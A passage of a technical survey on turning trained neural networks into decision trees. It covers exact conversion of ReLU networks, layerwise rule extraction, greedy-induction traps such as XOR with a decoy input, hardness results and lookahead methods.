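TREPAN relies only on samples of a network's outputs. A method that uses the weights can determine what the network does over whole ranges of inputs. For one common kind of network, it can construct an exactly equivalent tree without comparing candidate splits. Schetinin and colleagues cite several methods that use the network's internal structure in quite different ways.

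### Training every split at once

One of them grew out of the reverse problem of turning a tree into a network. As Li and colleagues explain, Sethi's earlier "entropy net" has a first-layer unit for each test in the tree and a second-layer unit for each leaf, and each output unit combines the leaves of one class. Hajnal (2026), in *A Geometrical Approach to Constructing Neural Networks for Perfect Training-Set Classification*, independently arrived at essentially the same construction and gives simple weights for it. The unit for a leaf gives weight 1 to each test that must be true on the path to that leaf, −1 to each test that must be false, and 0 to the rest. Its bias is 0.5 minus the number of tests that must be true. If the first test must be true and the second false, the unit computes $t_1 - t_2 - 0.5$, where each $t$ is 1 for true and 0 for false. This is positive only when $t_1 =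 1$ and $t_2 = 0$.

A decision tree converts into a neural network of about the same size. Hajnal grew a tree that correctly classifies all 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its splits are oblique, meaning each test compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold. The tree has 278 tests and 279 leaves, and the equivalent network has 567 units. The aim was only to fit the training images, so the result doesn't measure accuracy on new ones. Converting a network into a tree can increase its size far more.

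Sethi and Yoo used the mapping to avoid greedy induction. They proposed the method in *Structure-driven induction of decision tree classifiers through neural learning* (1997) and describe it in a patent, *System for constructing decision tree classifiers using structure-driven induction*. Their example of what greedy induction can miss has three yes-no inputs. The correct answer equals $x_1$ when $x_2$ is true and $x_3$ when $x_2$ is false. Over the eight possible cases, testing either $x_1$ or $x_3$ at the root gains 0.189 bits of information, while testing $x_2$ gains none. A greedy program therefore starts with $x_1$ or $x_3$ and builds a tree with five tests, although a tree that starts with $x_2$ needs only three.

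Sethi and Yoo start with a complete tree of a chosen depth $k$, whose tests are not yet set and whose $2^k$ leaves alternate between two classes. They convert this tree into a network and train it by backpropagation. The connections that encode the tree's shape stay fixed, so training changes only the tests, adjusting them all together to reduce the error of the whole tree. The units have a smooth transfer function during training because backpropagation requires one. Afterwards, Sethi and Yoo replace it with a step function and read the tree back from the network.

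Each class has several leaves, so the program must also decide which leaf should receive each example. It picks the leaf of the correct class that responds most strongly, provided the response is positive. To stop one leaf from taking everything, it limits each leaf to

$$\frac{2}{g}\,N_c$$

examples per pass through the data, where $N_c$ is the number of training examples in that leaf's class and $g$ is a setting between 2 and $2^k$. At $g = 2$ a single leaf may take its whole class. At $g = 2^k$ the examples have to spread evenly over all the leaves. The program prunes any leaf that never receives an example, so this setting controls the size of the tree.

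On the three-input example, the method found the tree with three tests. A harder problem was to tell whether a sonar echo came from a metal cylinder or a rock, using 60 measurements of each echo. Sethi and Yoo trained on 104 echoes and tested on another 104.

| Method | Leaves | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree, one feature per test | 9 | 75.2 |
| Greedy tree, several features per test | 2 | 80.0 |
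| All splits trained together | 4 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary network with 3 hidden units | – | 87.6 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because both methods could use weighted sums. The difference there is about eight echoes, and some of it may come from the larger tree. The 99.1 percent accuracy on noisy images of the ten digits is less relevant, because it came from ten trees with one test each, which have no later splits to take into account.

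Backpropagation stops making progress when no small change to the weights lowers the error, even if a very different set of tests would be better. So although the method removes the short-sightedness of greedy induction, it does not guarantee the best tree. It also cannot explain a network already trained in the ordinary way, because it trains a network that is a tree from the start.

### Rules that are always true of the network

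D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay start from an ordinary trained network. Their 2001 paper, *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, aims for soundness, which means that every extracted rule is true of the network. With yes-no inputs, running the network on every combination of inputs would guarantee soundness, but 30 inputs already give more than a billion combinations.

Their method avoids most of these runs by ordering the inputs according to their effect on the output, so that each run settles several other cases. For example, Craven's five-input network has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, so making $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ true, or $x_5$ false, can only raise the total. The network outputs "yes" when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true and $x_3$ and $x_5$ are false, so it must also output "yes" when $x_3$ becomes true. It outputs "no" when only $x_1$ is true, so it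 must also output "no" when $x_5$ becomes true as well.

Hidden units can break this ordering, because an input may raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. In that case, D'Avila Garcez and colleagues divide the network into parts in which the ordering holds, extract rules from each part and combine them. The combined rules remain sound, but they may not cover all of the network's behaviour. TREPAN's tree, by contrast, gives an answer for every input, but some of those answers differ from the network's.

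### Pruning the network before reading it

Setiono first shrinks the network. During training, a penalty in the loss pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. The program then removes connections with small weights, retrains the network, and repeats this as long as accuracy stays above a chosen level. It also drops any input that has lost all its connections.

Next, the program groups each remaining hidden unit's continuous activations into a few clusters and checks that the network stays accurate when it uses the cluster values instead. If three hidden units have three, two and two clusters, there are only 12 combinations, and the program can list the network's output for each. It then finds the input conditions that produce each cluster and substitutes them into the list. In NeuroRule (Setiono and Liu, 1996), the final conditions refer to intervals of single inputs. Their NeuroLinear (1997)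 keeps the weighted sums, so its conditions are oblique.

Pruning helps the reader by leaving fewer connections to explain. However, the rules then describe the pruned and retrained network, which may disagree with the original on some inputs. This is a drawback only if the aim is to explain the original network, and in the application to breast cancer diagnosis Setiono wanted a good classifier instead. In a 2000 paper, Setiono also selected the relevant inputs and removed incomplete records before training, and reported that this made the rules shorter and more accurate. Schetinin and colleagues also select inputs and remove examples, but they use the trained network to decide which.

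### One layer at a time

CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto introduced in 2001, uses ordinary tree growing to describe each layer of a network with one hidden layer. A small example shows the steps. Suppose a network should answer "class 1" if $|x_1 - x_2|$ exceeds 1 and "class 0" otherwise. Two hidden units are enough if they are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and 0 when it is not:

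$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

The network predicts class 1 if $y$ is positive. At most one hidden unit is on at a time, and it outputs the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$. For the input (3, 1), for example, $h_1$ is 2, $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is 1, so the network predicts class 1.

CRED first grows a tree that predicts the network's answer from the hidden units' activations. With enough examples, this tree needs just two tests, roughly "$h_1$ exceeds 1" and "$h_2$ exceeds 1". For each test, CRED then grows another tree that predicts its outcome from the original inputs. Finally, it substitutes the rules from these trees into the first tree and deletes self-contradictory rules and repeated conditions.

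This example goes wrong in the second step. The test "$h_1$ exceeds 1" means that $x_1 - x_2$ exceeds 1, and axis-parallel splits can only approximate this slanted boundary with a staircase. Halving the area where the staircase disagrees with the network takes about twice as many steps. Two tests on the hidden units describe the network perfectly, but CRED loses this description when it translates the tests into conditions on single inputs.

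DeepRED, by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), extends the procedure to any number of hidden layers. It describes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, that layer in terms of the one before, and so on down to the inputs. Substituting one layer's rules into another's can quickly increase the number of rules. If a rule has three conditions and each can be replaced by any of four rules from the layer below, substitution produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and the next layer can multiply them again. DeepRED therefore simplifies the rules after each substitution, and it can remove unimportant inputs at the start.

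On several tasks, DeepRED did better than a tree grown only on the network's answers. One was the XOR function, which is true when an odd number of inputs are true. No single input has any information gain at the root for XOR, so a greedy program has no basis for choosing its first split. A hidden unit that responds to a combination of inputs can have a substantial gain, so access to the hidden layers gives greedy induction better features to choose from. Each tree in CRED and DeepRED can still suffer from a bad early split, however.

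### An exact tree for a ReLU network

If all the hidden units are ReLUs, no approximation is necessary. A ReLU that is off contributes nothing, and one that is on passes its weighted sum along unchanged. With one hidden layer, the output is

$$y = W_2\,S\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ hold the biases, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Among inputs that share the same on-off pattern, $S$ is constant and the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the inputs. The network is therefore piecewise linear. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the inputs with a given pattern form a convex region, which has flat sides and no dents, and that each unit in the pattern contributes one linear condition.

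A ReLU network can be turned into a tree in which each level tests whether one hidden unit is on, starting with the first layer. When a path reaches the second layer, the earlier tests have determined which first-layer units are on, so each second-layer unit's sum is also a weighted sum of the original inputs. Every test is therefore an oblique split. At the end of the path, the output is another weighted sum of the inputs, and a final test turns it into a class. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) both prove that trees of this kind give the same output as the network for every input. The tree still gives the same class if the output unit is logistic, because that unit exceeds 0.5 exactly when its sum is positive. If the hidden units are logistic, a tree of this kind can only approximate the network,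 because their curves have no straight pieces.

For the network that tests whether $|x_1 - x_2|$ exceeds 1, two hidden units allow four on-off patterns. One is impossible, since $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ cannot both be positive. Leaving it out gives this tree:

```
x1 − x2 > 0 (unit 1 on, unit 2 off):
    x1 − x2 > 1: class 1
    otherwise: class 0
otherwise (unit 1 off):
    x2 − x1 > 0 (unit 2 on):
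        x2 − x1 > 1: class 1
        otherwise: class 0
    otherwise (both units off): class 0
```

The tree gives the same output as the network on every possible input. The conversion takes each test from the weights rather than choosing the split that looks best, so it cannot get stuck with a bad early choice as C4.5 or TREPAN can.

But the tree is not the smallest one. It has four tests, and two would do:

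```
x1 − x2 > 1: class 1
otherwise:
    x2 − x1 > 1: class 1
    otherwise: class 0
```

The exact conversion tests whether each unit is on, even when the answer doesn't affect the class. In this example, a person can see the shorter tree immediately, but in a large network, finding the smallest equivalent tree is a search problem that the conversion doesn't solve.

### How large exact trees become

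A full tree has up to $2^m$ on-off patterns for $m$ hidden units, which is 1,024 for 10 units and over a million for 20. Many of these patterns may be impossible, and others may never occur in the data. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) measured the sizes of such trees after pruning. They compared EC-DT, their program for the exact conversion, with C5 and Deep C-Net. C5, the successor to C4.5, grew axis-parallel trees to imitate the network. Deep C-Net uses C5 to predict the network's output from the last hidden layer, as CRED does, then uses the network's weights to turn the tests into oblique conditions on the inputs.

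They trained 100 networks on each of 16 standard datasets, every network with two hidden layers of five units. The results for four of the datasets show how much the methods differ:

| | Banknotes | Balance scale | Satellite images | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of tree grown from the data (%) | 98.4 | 79.3 | 86.3 | 99.9 |
| Accuracy of network (%) | 99.8 | 95.1 | 89.2 | 94.4 |
| Accuracy of EC-DT (%) | 99.8 | 95.1 | 89.2 | 94.4 |
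| Accuracy of Deep C-Net (%) | 99.7 | 92.3 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Accuracy of C5 imitating network (%) | 98.2 | 78.0 | 85.1 | 86.8 |
| Leaves in EC-DT tree | 45.7 | 20.4 | 80.9 | 28.9 |
| Leaves in Deep C-Net tree | 3.9 | 9.2 | 38.6 | 7.7 |
| Leaves in C5 tree | 12.1 | 19.0 | 70.8 | 48.3 |

The EC-DT trees matched the networks' accuracy on all 16 datasets. The trees' average size ranged from about 10 to 81 leaves, far below the limit of 1,024. The proof of equivalence applies only to the tree before pruning. Pruning uses the data to decide which branches to drop, so a pruned tree could differ from the network on an unusual input.

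These trees are also harder to read than their number of leaves suggests. The skin dataset is used to recognise human skin from the red, green and blue values of an image patch. One C5 rule classifies a patch as skin if blue exceeds 92, green is at most 157 and red exceeds 231. The corresponding example from EC-DT has 11 conditions, the first of which is −0.47 × blue + 1.51 × green + 0.04 × red > −5.23. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing the resulting regions on a colour map instead of printing the conditions, which works for three colours but not for the 60 measurements of a sonar echo.

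EC-DT also reproduces the network's mistakes. On the skin data, a tree grown directly from the data was right 99.9 percent of the time, but the networks were right only 94.4 percent of the time, and EC-DT copied their errors. It did the same on an artificial problem where the classes lie on either side of a circular arc. Networks with two layers of three units averaged 78.6 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 18.7 points, probably because some training runs had gone badly. The exact trees had the same average and standard deviation. Although exact conversion cannot get trapped in a local optimum, the tree still inherits the errors of a network that got trapped during training.

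Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, reduce the size of the tree while still guaranteeing that it matches the network exactly. Before adding a split, their algorithm uses linear programming to check whether any input could reach each side, and it skips the split if one side is unreachable. They prove that the tree's size grows only polynomially with the width of the hidden layers when the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers are fixed.

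The reason is easiest to see with two inputs and one hidden layer, where each unit corresponds to a line across a plane. The lines from 32 units can divide the plane into at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 regions, so at most 529 of the roughly 4.3 billion on-off patterns are possible. Chang and colleagues tested the method on two standard control problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill, which has two inputs, and balancing a pole on a cart, which has four. Every conversion took less than a minute, but the pole trees grew faster with network size than the car trees, which they attribute to the extra inputs.

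They wanted trees that software could check, like Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees. For the car, proving that a controller reaches its goal was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network. For the pole, it was up to twice as fast. Because the tree matches the network exactly, a proof about the tree also holds for the network, without the kind of $H\epsilon$ term that made the guarantee useless for the drones.

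With many inputs, exponential growth can be unavoidable. Consider a network that answers "class 1" if $|x_1| + |x_2| + \dots + |x_n|$ exceeds 1. It needs only $2n$ hidden units, two for each absolute value. Its decision boundary has $2^n$ flat faces, one for each choice of signs in

$$\pm x_1 \pm x_2 \pm \dots \pm x_n = 1$$

A tree's output can change only at a test, so an exact tree of oblique splits needs a separate test for every face. That means at least 1,024 tests with 10 inputs and 20 hidden units, and over a million with 20 inputs and 40 units. No pruning method can use fewer and keep the tree exact. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) make use of this difference in size between network and tree in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, which shows that $M$ neurons are enough to represent an oblique tree with $2^M$ leaves, because the branches share their parameters.

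A more recent program, RENTT, builds only the branches that training examples reach, so its tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, compared its running time with EC-DT's on small networks and extrapolated to 10,000 hidden units. They estimate that RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, while EC-DT would take about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. The exact figures are unreliable so far outside the measured range, but the difference between the two approaches is real.

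This saving weakens the guarantee, because a new input may switch on a combination of units that no training example did. The tree then has no branch for that input until the program goes back to the network and adds one. This could happen often. Gopinath and colleagues point out that the full on-off pattern of one input may apply only to that input and a few very similar ones. A path that specifies the state of 10,000 units is also too long to read. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may be too complex to understand, and use them to calculate how much each input contributed to a decision.

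A readable tree has to be much smaller than these, and shrinking it usually brings back the search that exact conversion avoids. On the banknote data, Deep C-Net needed 3.9 leaves to EC-DT's 45.7 and lost only 0.1 points of accuracy. But it uses C5 to choose tests on the last hidden layer one at a time, so an early choice can again rule out a better tree.

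## What it means for a tree to be trapped in a local solution

In *Neural-Network Techniques for Visual Mining Clinical Electroencephalograms*, Schetinin, Schult and Brazhnikov (2005) give the risk that a poor search produced the tree as their reason for proposing a new method. They accept that one can sometimes turn a trained network into tree rules, citing D'Avila Garcez and colleagues and Sethi and Yoo. But they warn, citing Kovalerchuk and Vityaev's book on financial data mining, that in general there is no guarantee that the resulting tree "was not trapped in a local solution". They do not define the phrase.

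In their book, Kovalerchuk and Vityaev discuss why a single tree often predicts worse than a group of trees that vote. They take three reasons from a 1997 article by Dietterich: too little training data, too hard a search, and a set of candidate models that lacks the right one. Finding the smallest tree or network that fits a training set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Programs therefore search by rules of thumb, and network training finds only locally optimal weights.

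That passage is about learning from data, but it also applies to extraction because most extraction methods grow their trees with the same heuristics. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (Shikuri and Fujisawa, 2025) notes this about trees that stand in for opaque models. The passage applies less well to the two cited examples, because neither method grows a tree one split at a time.

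### A definition

Whether a tree is trapped depends on how one measures error, how large the tree may be, and what changes the program can make to it. Let $L(T)$ be the share of inputs on which tree $T$ gives the wrong answer:

$$L(T) = \Pr[T(x) \neq f(x)]$$

Here $f$ is the network if the aim is to describe it, and the correct labelling if the aim is to replace it. Let $N(T)$ be the set of trees that the program can reach from $T$ in one move without exceeding the size limit, which may be a number of leaves or a depth. Then $T$ is a local solution if

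$$L(T') \geq L(T) \text{ for every } T' \in N(T), \quad \text{but} \quad L(T^*) < L(T) \text{ for some } T^* \text{ within the limit.}$$

Without the size limit, a greedy program can usually reduce the error by adding more tests, so almost no tree would count as trapped.

C4.5 can add a test at a leaf or prune one away, but it never puts a new test at the root and rebuilds the rest. For this reason, Esmeir and Markovitch argue in *Lookahead-based Algorithms for Anytime Induction of Decision Trees* (2004) that pruning often cannot undo a wrong early choice. Sethi and Yoo's program instead makes small changes to all the weights at once, so a tree that traps C4.5 does not necessarily trap their program.

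### Other reasons for a poor tree

An extracted tree can be poor without being trapped, for example because the network's training stopped at a bad set of weights. To reduce this risk, Schetinin and colleagues recommend training each candidate network many times, say 100, from different random starting weights. High fidelity to the network does not rule this problem out, so one also has to check the network's answers against correct labels.

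Too few queries can also trap a tree. The right test may have the highest gain over all inputs but not in the sample, and a larger sample corrects this. The location of the queries matters too. Kovalerchuk and Vityaev give the example of a trading rule to sell if today's price is above tomorrow's forecast and buy if it is below. A few examples with nearly equal prices show exactly where "buy" turns into "sell", which thousands of examples with a large price difference do not.

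The tests that the tree may use can also be too weak for the function. Kovalerchuk and Vityaev consider rules that are true if both conditions in at least one of several pairs hold, such as "$x_1$ and $x_2$, or $x_3$ and $x_4$". They compare the size of one tree for the whole rule with the total size of a set of small trees, one for each pair:

| Pairs of conditions | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in separate small trees |
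|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 61 | 20 |
| 5 | 125 | 25 |
| 10 | 4,093 | 50 |

These counts include leaves. Each additional pair roughly doubles the size of the single tree, because the tree must check all the other pairs on two separate branches, one where the pair's first condition fails and one where the first holds but the second fails. So the number of nodes for $k$ pairs satisfies $N(k) = 2N(k-1) + 3$, which gives $2^{k+2} - 3$.

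Even the smallest possible tree for ten pairs is very large, so greedy induction is not to blame for this growth. In 2004, Fiat and Pechyony proved that a simple greedy method builds a tree of optimal size for rules of this kind. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019) show in *Top-down induction of decision trees* that splitting by information gain leads to the same choices here if all combinations of inputs are equally common. If a single test could check both conditions of a pair, ten tests and eleven leaves would be enough.

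### A trap with three inputs

Greedy splitting causes a different problem: a small, accurate tree exists, and the program does not find it. Suppose the correct answer $y$ is $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. A third input $x_3$ is a decoy. It has no influence on the answer but happens to agree with it 75 percent of the time. Sixteen typical cases look like this:

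| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y$ | Cases with $x_3 = 0$ | Cases with $x_3 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Half of the cases have $y = 1$, so the entropy at the root is 1 bit. Among the eight cases with $x_1 = 0$, four have $y = 1$, and the same is true of the eight with $x_1 = 1$. Testing $x_1$ therefore gains no information, and neither does testing $x_2$. Among the eight cases with $x_3 = 1$, six have $y = 1$, which gives an entropy of 0.811 bits. Among the eight with $x_3 = 0$, two have $y = 1$, which gives the same entropy. Testing the decoy $x_3$ therefore gains 0.189 bits, so it becomes the root.

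The next level brings no improvement. When $x_3 = 1$, splitting on either $x_1$ or $x_2$ produces two groups of four, each with three cases of $y = 1$ and one of $y = 0$. The proportions are the same as before the split, so the gain is zero. A depth-2 tree that starts with $x_3$ is right in 75 percent of cases, whatever its other tests are, while one that tests $x_1$ and then $x_2$ is always right. With a depth limit of 2, the greedy tree is therefore a local solution.

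A program that stops when no test has any gain will keep only the test on $x_3$. One that continues regardless will reach 100 percent at depth 3, but with eight leaves instead of four. Kearns and Mansour's guarantee does not apply, because its condition fails. If one weights the cases so that $x_3$ is no longer informative, no test on a single input does better than guessing.

Suppose a network has learned the XOR function perfectly and an extraction program uses it to label the same 16 cases. The labels stay the same, so the gains do too, and the program again starts with $x_3$. Using more cases in the same proportions would not change this.

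Drawing each input independently, as TREPAN does by default, removes the decoy's advantage. The network ignores $x_3$, so in the generated data $x_3$ is unrelated to the answer and its gain also falls to zero. All three inputs are then tied. If the program picks $x_1$ or $x_2$, the other one separates the classes at the next level and the tree is as small as possible. If it picks $x_3$, the tree again has eight leaves.

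With more irrelevant inputs, a lucky choice becomes less likely. If the program breaks every tie at random, the finished tree averages about 5 leaves with 3 inputs, 90 with 10 inputs, and 22,000 with 20 inputs, although four leaves are enough in every case. Blanc and colleagues point out that no impurity measure, including entropy and the Gini criterion that CART uses, avoids this problem, since all of them give every input a gain of zero. In a finite sample, the gains are not exactly zero, but the highest one is determined by chance.

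Real-valued inputs can produce the same trap. An exercise by Schetinin and colleagues defines $y$ as 1 when $x_1 x_2 > 0$, with both inputs between −1 and 1. If all values are equally likely, no threshold on either input has any gain. Yet a tree that tests whether $x_1 > 0$ and then whether $x_2 > 0$ classifies every case correctly, except when an input is exactly 0.

### A better use of the oracle

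Since the network can label any input, the program can measure something other than information gain. Blanc and colleagues study trees that split on the input with the most influence, defined as the probability that flipping this input alone changes the answer:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = \Pr[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})]$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with its $i$-th input flipped. To estimate the influence, a program draws an input, runs the network on it, flips one value, and runs the network again. In the XOR example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have an influence of 1, and $x_3$ has an influence of 0. The program chooses the right root and builds the four-leaf tree.

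*Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020) treats the need for such queries as a serious practical limitation, because someone with only a fixed dataset cannot make them. An extraction program can make them, but flipping one input at a time may produce unrealistic combinations when the inputs depend on one another, as happened when TREPAN generated data for the telephone-fault problem. The influence would then partly reflect network behaviour that never matters in use.

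Influence does not always identify the best root either. In Sethi and Yoo's example, the answer equals $x_1$ when $x_2$ is true and $x_3$ when $x_2$ is false, and the smallest tree has $x_2$ at its root. Flipping $x_1$ changes the answer only when $x_2$ is true, flipping $x_3$ changes it only when $x_2$ is false, and flipping $x_2$ changes it only when $x_1$ and $x_3$ differ. All three variables have an influence of 0.5, so choosing the root by influence is arbitrary. Information gain does worse because it ranks $x_2$ last.

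Blanc and colleagues prove how far trees built by influence can fall short. If some tree with $s$ leaves computes a function of yes-no inputs exactly, and all combinations of inputs are equally likely, their method reaches an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with no more than

$$s^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon)\,\log(1/\varepsilon))}$$

leaves. For a fixed error, the exponent grows with $\log s$. They also construct functions for which the method needs nearly that many leaves, so a better analysis could not reduce the bound much. If the tree has to be exact, the penalty can be exponential in $s$.

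### Greedy trees without XOR

In many real problems, unlike in XOR, each input pushes the answer in a consistent direction. For example, a higher cholesterol reading may make a diagnosis of heart disease more likely, but never less likely. Functions with this property are called monotone. For them, splitting on the most influential input also means splitting on the one with the highest information gain, again if all combinations of inputs are equally likely.

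Blanc and colleagues prove that even some monotone functions defeat ID3, C4.5, CART and every other method that chooses splits by impurity. For any fixed error below one half, there are monotone functions with an exact tree of $s$ leaves for which these methods need at least

$$s^{\tilde{\Omega}(\sqrt[4]{\log s})}$$

leaves. The tilde means that the formula omits smaller logarithmic factors. No fixed power of $s$ is enough for all these functions, which disproves a conjecture that Lee made in 2009. Blanc and colleagues consider this more robust evidence against greedy methods than XOR, though still only theoretical. The exponent grows extremely slowly and the formula leaves out constants, so it does not predict how much a reader would lose on a tree of 20 leaves.

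A trained network is rarely identical to any small tree, and a later result allows for this. *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (2020) covers monotone functions with real-valued inputs, provided that the inputs are independent. It proves that the usual greedy methods come within $\varepsilon$ of the error of the best balanced tree with $s$ leaves, using a tree of size

$$s^{\tilde{O}((\log s)/\varepsilon^2)}$$

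TREPAN's generated data roughly satisfy the independence condition at the root. But the guarantee has little practical value, because an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 puts a factor of 100 in the exponent.

### Why the smallest tree is hard to find

These results concern particular greedy methods. A different program might avoid their mistakes, but any fast program is limited in what it can guarantee. In 1976, Hyafil and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to find a tree that minimises the average number of tests needed to identify a case. Later work showed that minimising other measures, including the size of the tree, is also hard. Kovalerchuk and Vityaev's remark about search is based on this result.

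It was long unclear whether the problem remained hard for a program that could query the function. Koch, Strassle and Tan proved in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) that finding a tree of the smallest possible size is NP-hard even with queries. Their *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (2024) extended this to finding a tree within any constant factor of the smallest size, for example twice or ten times as large. They name the conversion of a trained model into a tree as a motivation for studying queries, so this is the hardness result most relevant to extraction.

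The proof starts from the problem of placing cameras at as few junctions on a road map as possible, so that every road has a camera at one or both ends. Even coming within a certain small percentage of the minimum is known to be NP-hard. Koch and colleagues define a function with one yes-no input per junction. It outputs "yes" only if exactly two inputs are "yes" and their junctions are the two ends of a road. A padded version of this function has a small tree if a few cameras are enough, and only larger trees if many are needed. A fast program that always found nearly the smallest tree would therefore also solve the camera problem.

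This first step rules out only factors slightly above 1. To increase the factor, Koch and colleagues combine $r$ separate copies of the function with XOR, which raises the ratio between the two tree sizes to the power $r$. If the ratio starts at 1.1, eight copies raise it above 2, and 25 copies raise it above 10. The difficult part is to prove that no tree can save space by handling several copies together, even if it is allowed a few mistakes.

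For each factor, the theorem rules out a fast method only if the tree's error must be below some small constant. It therefore leaves open whether a fast extraction method could always find a small tree with, say, 90 percent fidelity when one exists. The fastest known method with a guarantee, which Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published in 1989, takes time $n^{O(\log s)}$ for $n$ inputs and can return a tree of similar size. Unlike C4.5, it builds the tree from the bottom up.

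The difficulty remains even when the search starts from an exact tree, such as one converted from a ReLU network. Zantema and Bodlaender proved in 2000 that finding the smallest tree equivalent to a given tree is NP-hard, even with yes-no inputs. Sieling later proved that approximating the smallest size is also hard. Koch and colleagues show that this is still true if the new tree only has to agree with the old one on most of a given set of inputs.

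Schetinin and colleagues are right that extraction comes with no guarantee, but the hardness results do not prove that a particular extracted tree is trapped or show how often trees are. NP-hardness means that some cases are difficult, and most cases in practice may be easy. Murthy and Salzberg (1995), in *Decision Tree Induction*, generated random trees and data for which those trees were the smallest possible, and found that greedy trees needed only slightly more leaves, for instance 9.8 on average instead of 8. This is a weak test of the trap, because random trees of this kind seldom contain a pattern like XOR, in which each input looks useless until the tree has tested the other.

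### Looking more than one split ahead

An obvious remedy is to judge each test by the splits that can follow it. With a lookahead of two levels, the program tries each test, finds the best next test in each branch, and measures how mixed the resulting groups are. In the XOR example, testing $x_1$ and then $x_2$ removes the whole bit of entropy, while testing $x_3$ and then anything else removes only 0.189 bits. The program therefore chooses $x_1$ or $x_2$ as the root instead of $x_3$.

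But an XOR of $n$ inputs needs $n$ levels of lookahead, and the running time rises steeply with each level. On a problem with 11 yes-no inputs, Esmeir and Markovitch's program took about 0.15 seconds with three levels and 1.2 seconds with four. At that rate of growth, ten levels would take more than three days.

Lookahead can also make the tree worse. In *Lookahead and Pathology in Decision Tree Induction*, their other 1995 paper, Murthy and Salzberg compared a very large number of trees grown with and without lookahead. The greedy trees were just as accurate, and lookahead sometimes produced trees that were both larger and less accurate, which they call pathology.

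Lookahead doesn't always produce a better tree. It measures how mixed the groups are after a few levels, and a test that scores well there may still need many more tests below it. It also compares many more possibilities on the same examples. With 20 yes-no inputs, a greedy program compares 20 tests at the root, while a program that looks two levels ahead compares 20 × 19 × 19 = 7,220 small trees. With few examples, one of those trees is likely to look good by chance.

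Esmeir and Markovitch therefore tried a different way of looking ahead. For each candidate test, their program LSID3 quickly grows several complete trees below it, choosing splits at random but favouring those with a high gain. It keeps the smallest tree found in each branch, adds up their sizes, and picks the candidate with the lowest total. They compared it with ID3 and with two-level lookahead on 17 datasets. Five of them show the range of results:

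| | ID3 | Two-level lookahead | LSID3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of 5 inputs: accuracy (%) | 54.4 | 56.8 | 99.9 |
| XOR of 5 inputs: leaves | 91.7 | 78.5 | 32.2 |
| 20-input multiplexer: accuracy (%) | 63.3 | 96.5 | 98.1 |
| 20-input multiplexer: leaves | 168.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 |
| Tic-tac-toe: accuracy (%) | 85.5 | 84.5 | 87.7 |
| Tic-tac-toe: leaves | 188.5 | 176.6 | 151.2 |
| Make of car: accuracy (%) | 78.9 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
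| Make of car: leaves | 53.7 | 56.7 | 36.8 |
| Breast cancer: accuracy (%) | 67.1 | 65.1 | 67.0 |
| Breast cancer: leaves | 130.4 | 124.4 | 99.7 |

The XOR data had 200 examples, with five relevant inputs and five irrelevant ones. ID3 did little better than guessing, even though its trees had almost three times the 32 leaves that the function requires. The multiplexer is a larger version of Sethi and Yoo's example, in which four inputs determine which of 16 others gives the answer. Both problems have a small tree that greedy induction failed to find.

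On the other three datasets, better search made much less difference. When predicting the make of car, two-level lookahead gave slightly larger and less accurate trees than ID3, though the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Esmeir and Markovitch saw this pathology more clearly with three-level lookahead on tic-tac-toe. On breast cancer, C4.5 beat the other three programs, with 72.7 percent accuracy and only 11.5 leaves, because it prunes, while the others had to fit every training example, including the noisy ones.

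*Efficient Lookahead Decision Trees* (2024) attributes the limited use of lookahead to the heavy computation it requires and to conflicting evidence about its benefits. More recent methods try to keep the benefits while avoiding the drawbacks. Last and Roizman propose a new lookahead heuristic in *Avoiding the look-ahead pathology of decision tree learning*. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) search exhaustively near the root and split greedily below it.

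Lookahead may be more useful for extraction than these experiments suggest. They used fixed sets of examples, where a longer search is more likely to fit coincidences and mislabelled cases. A network can label as many new inputs as the program needs, and always gives the same input the same label. The program could therefore check a promising combination of tests on new inputs before committing to the first test.

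## Selecting inputs, removing errors and splitting recursively: the method of Schetinin and colleagues

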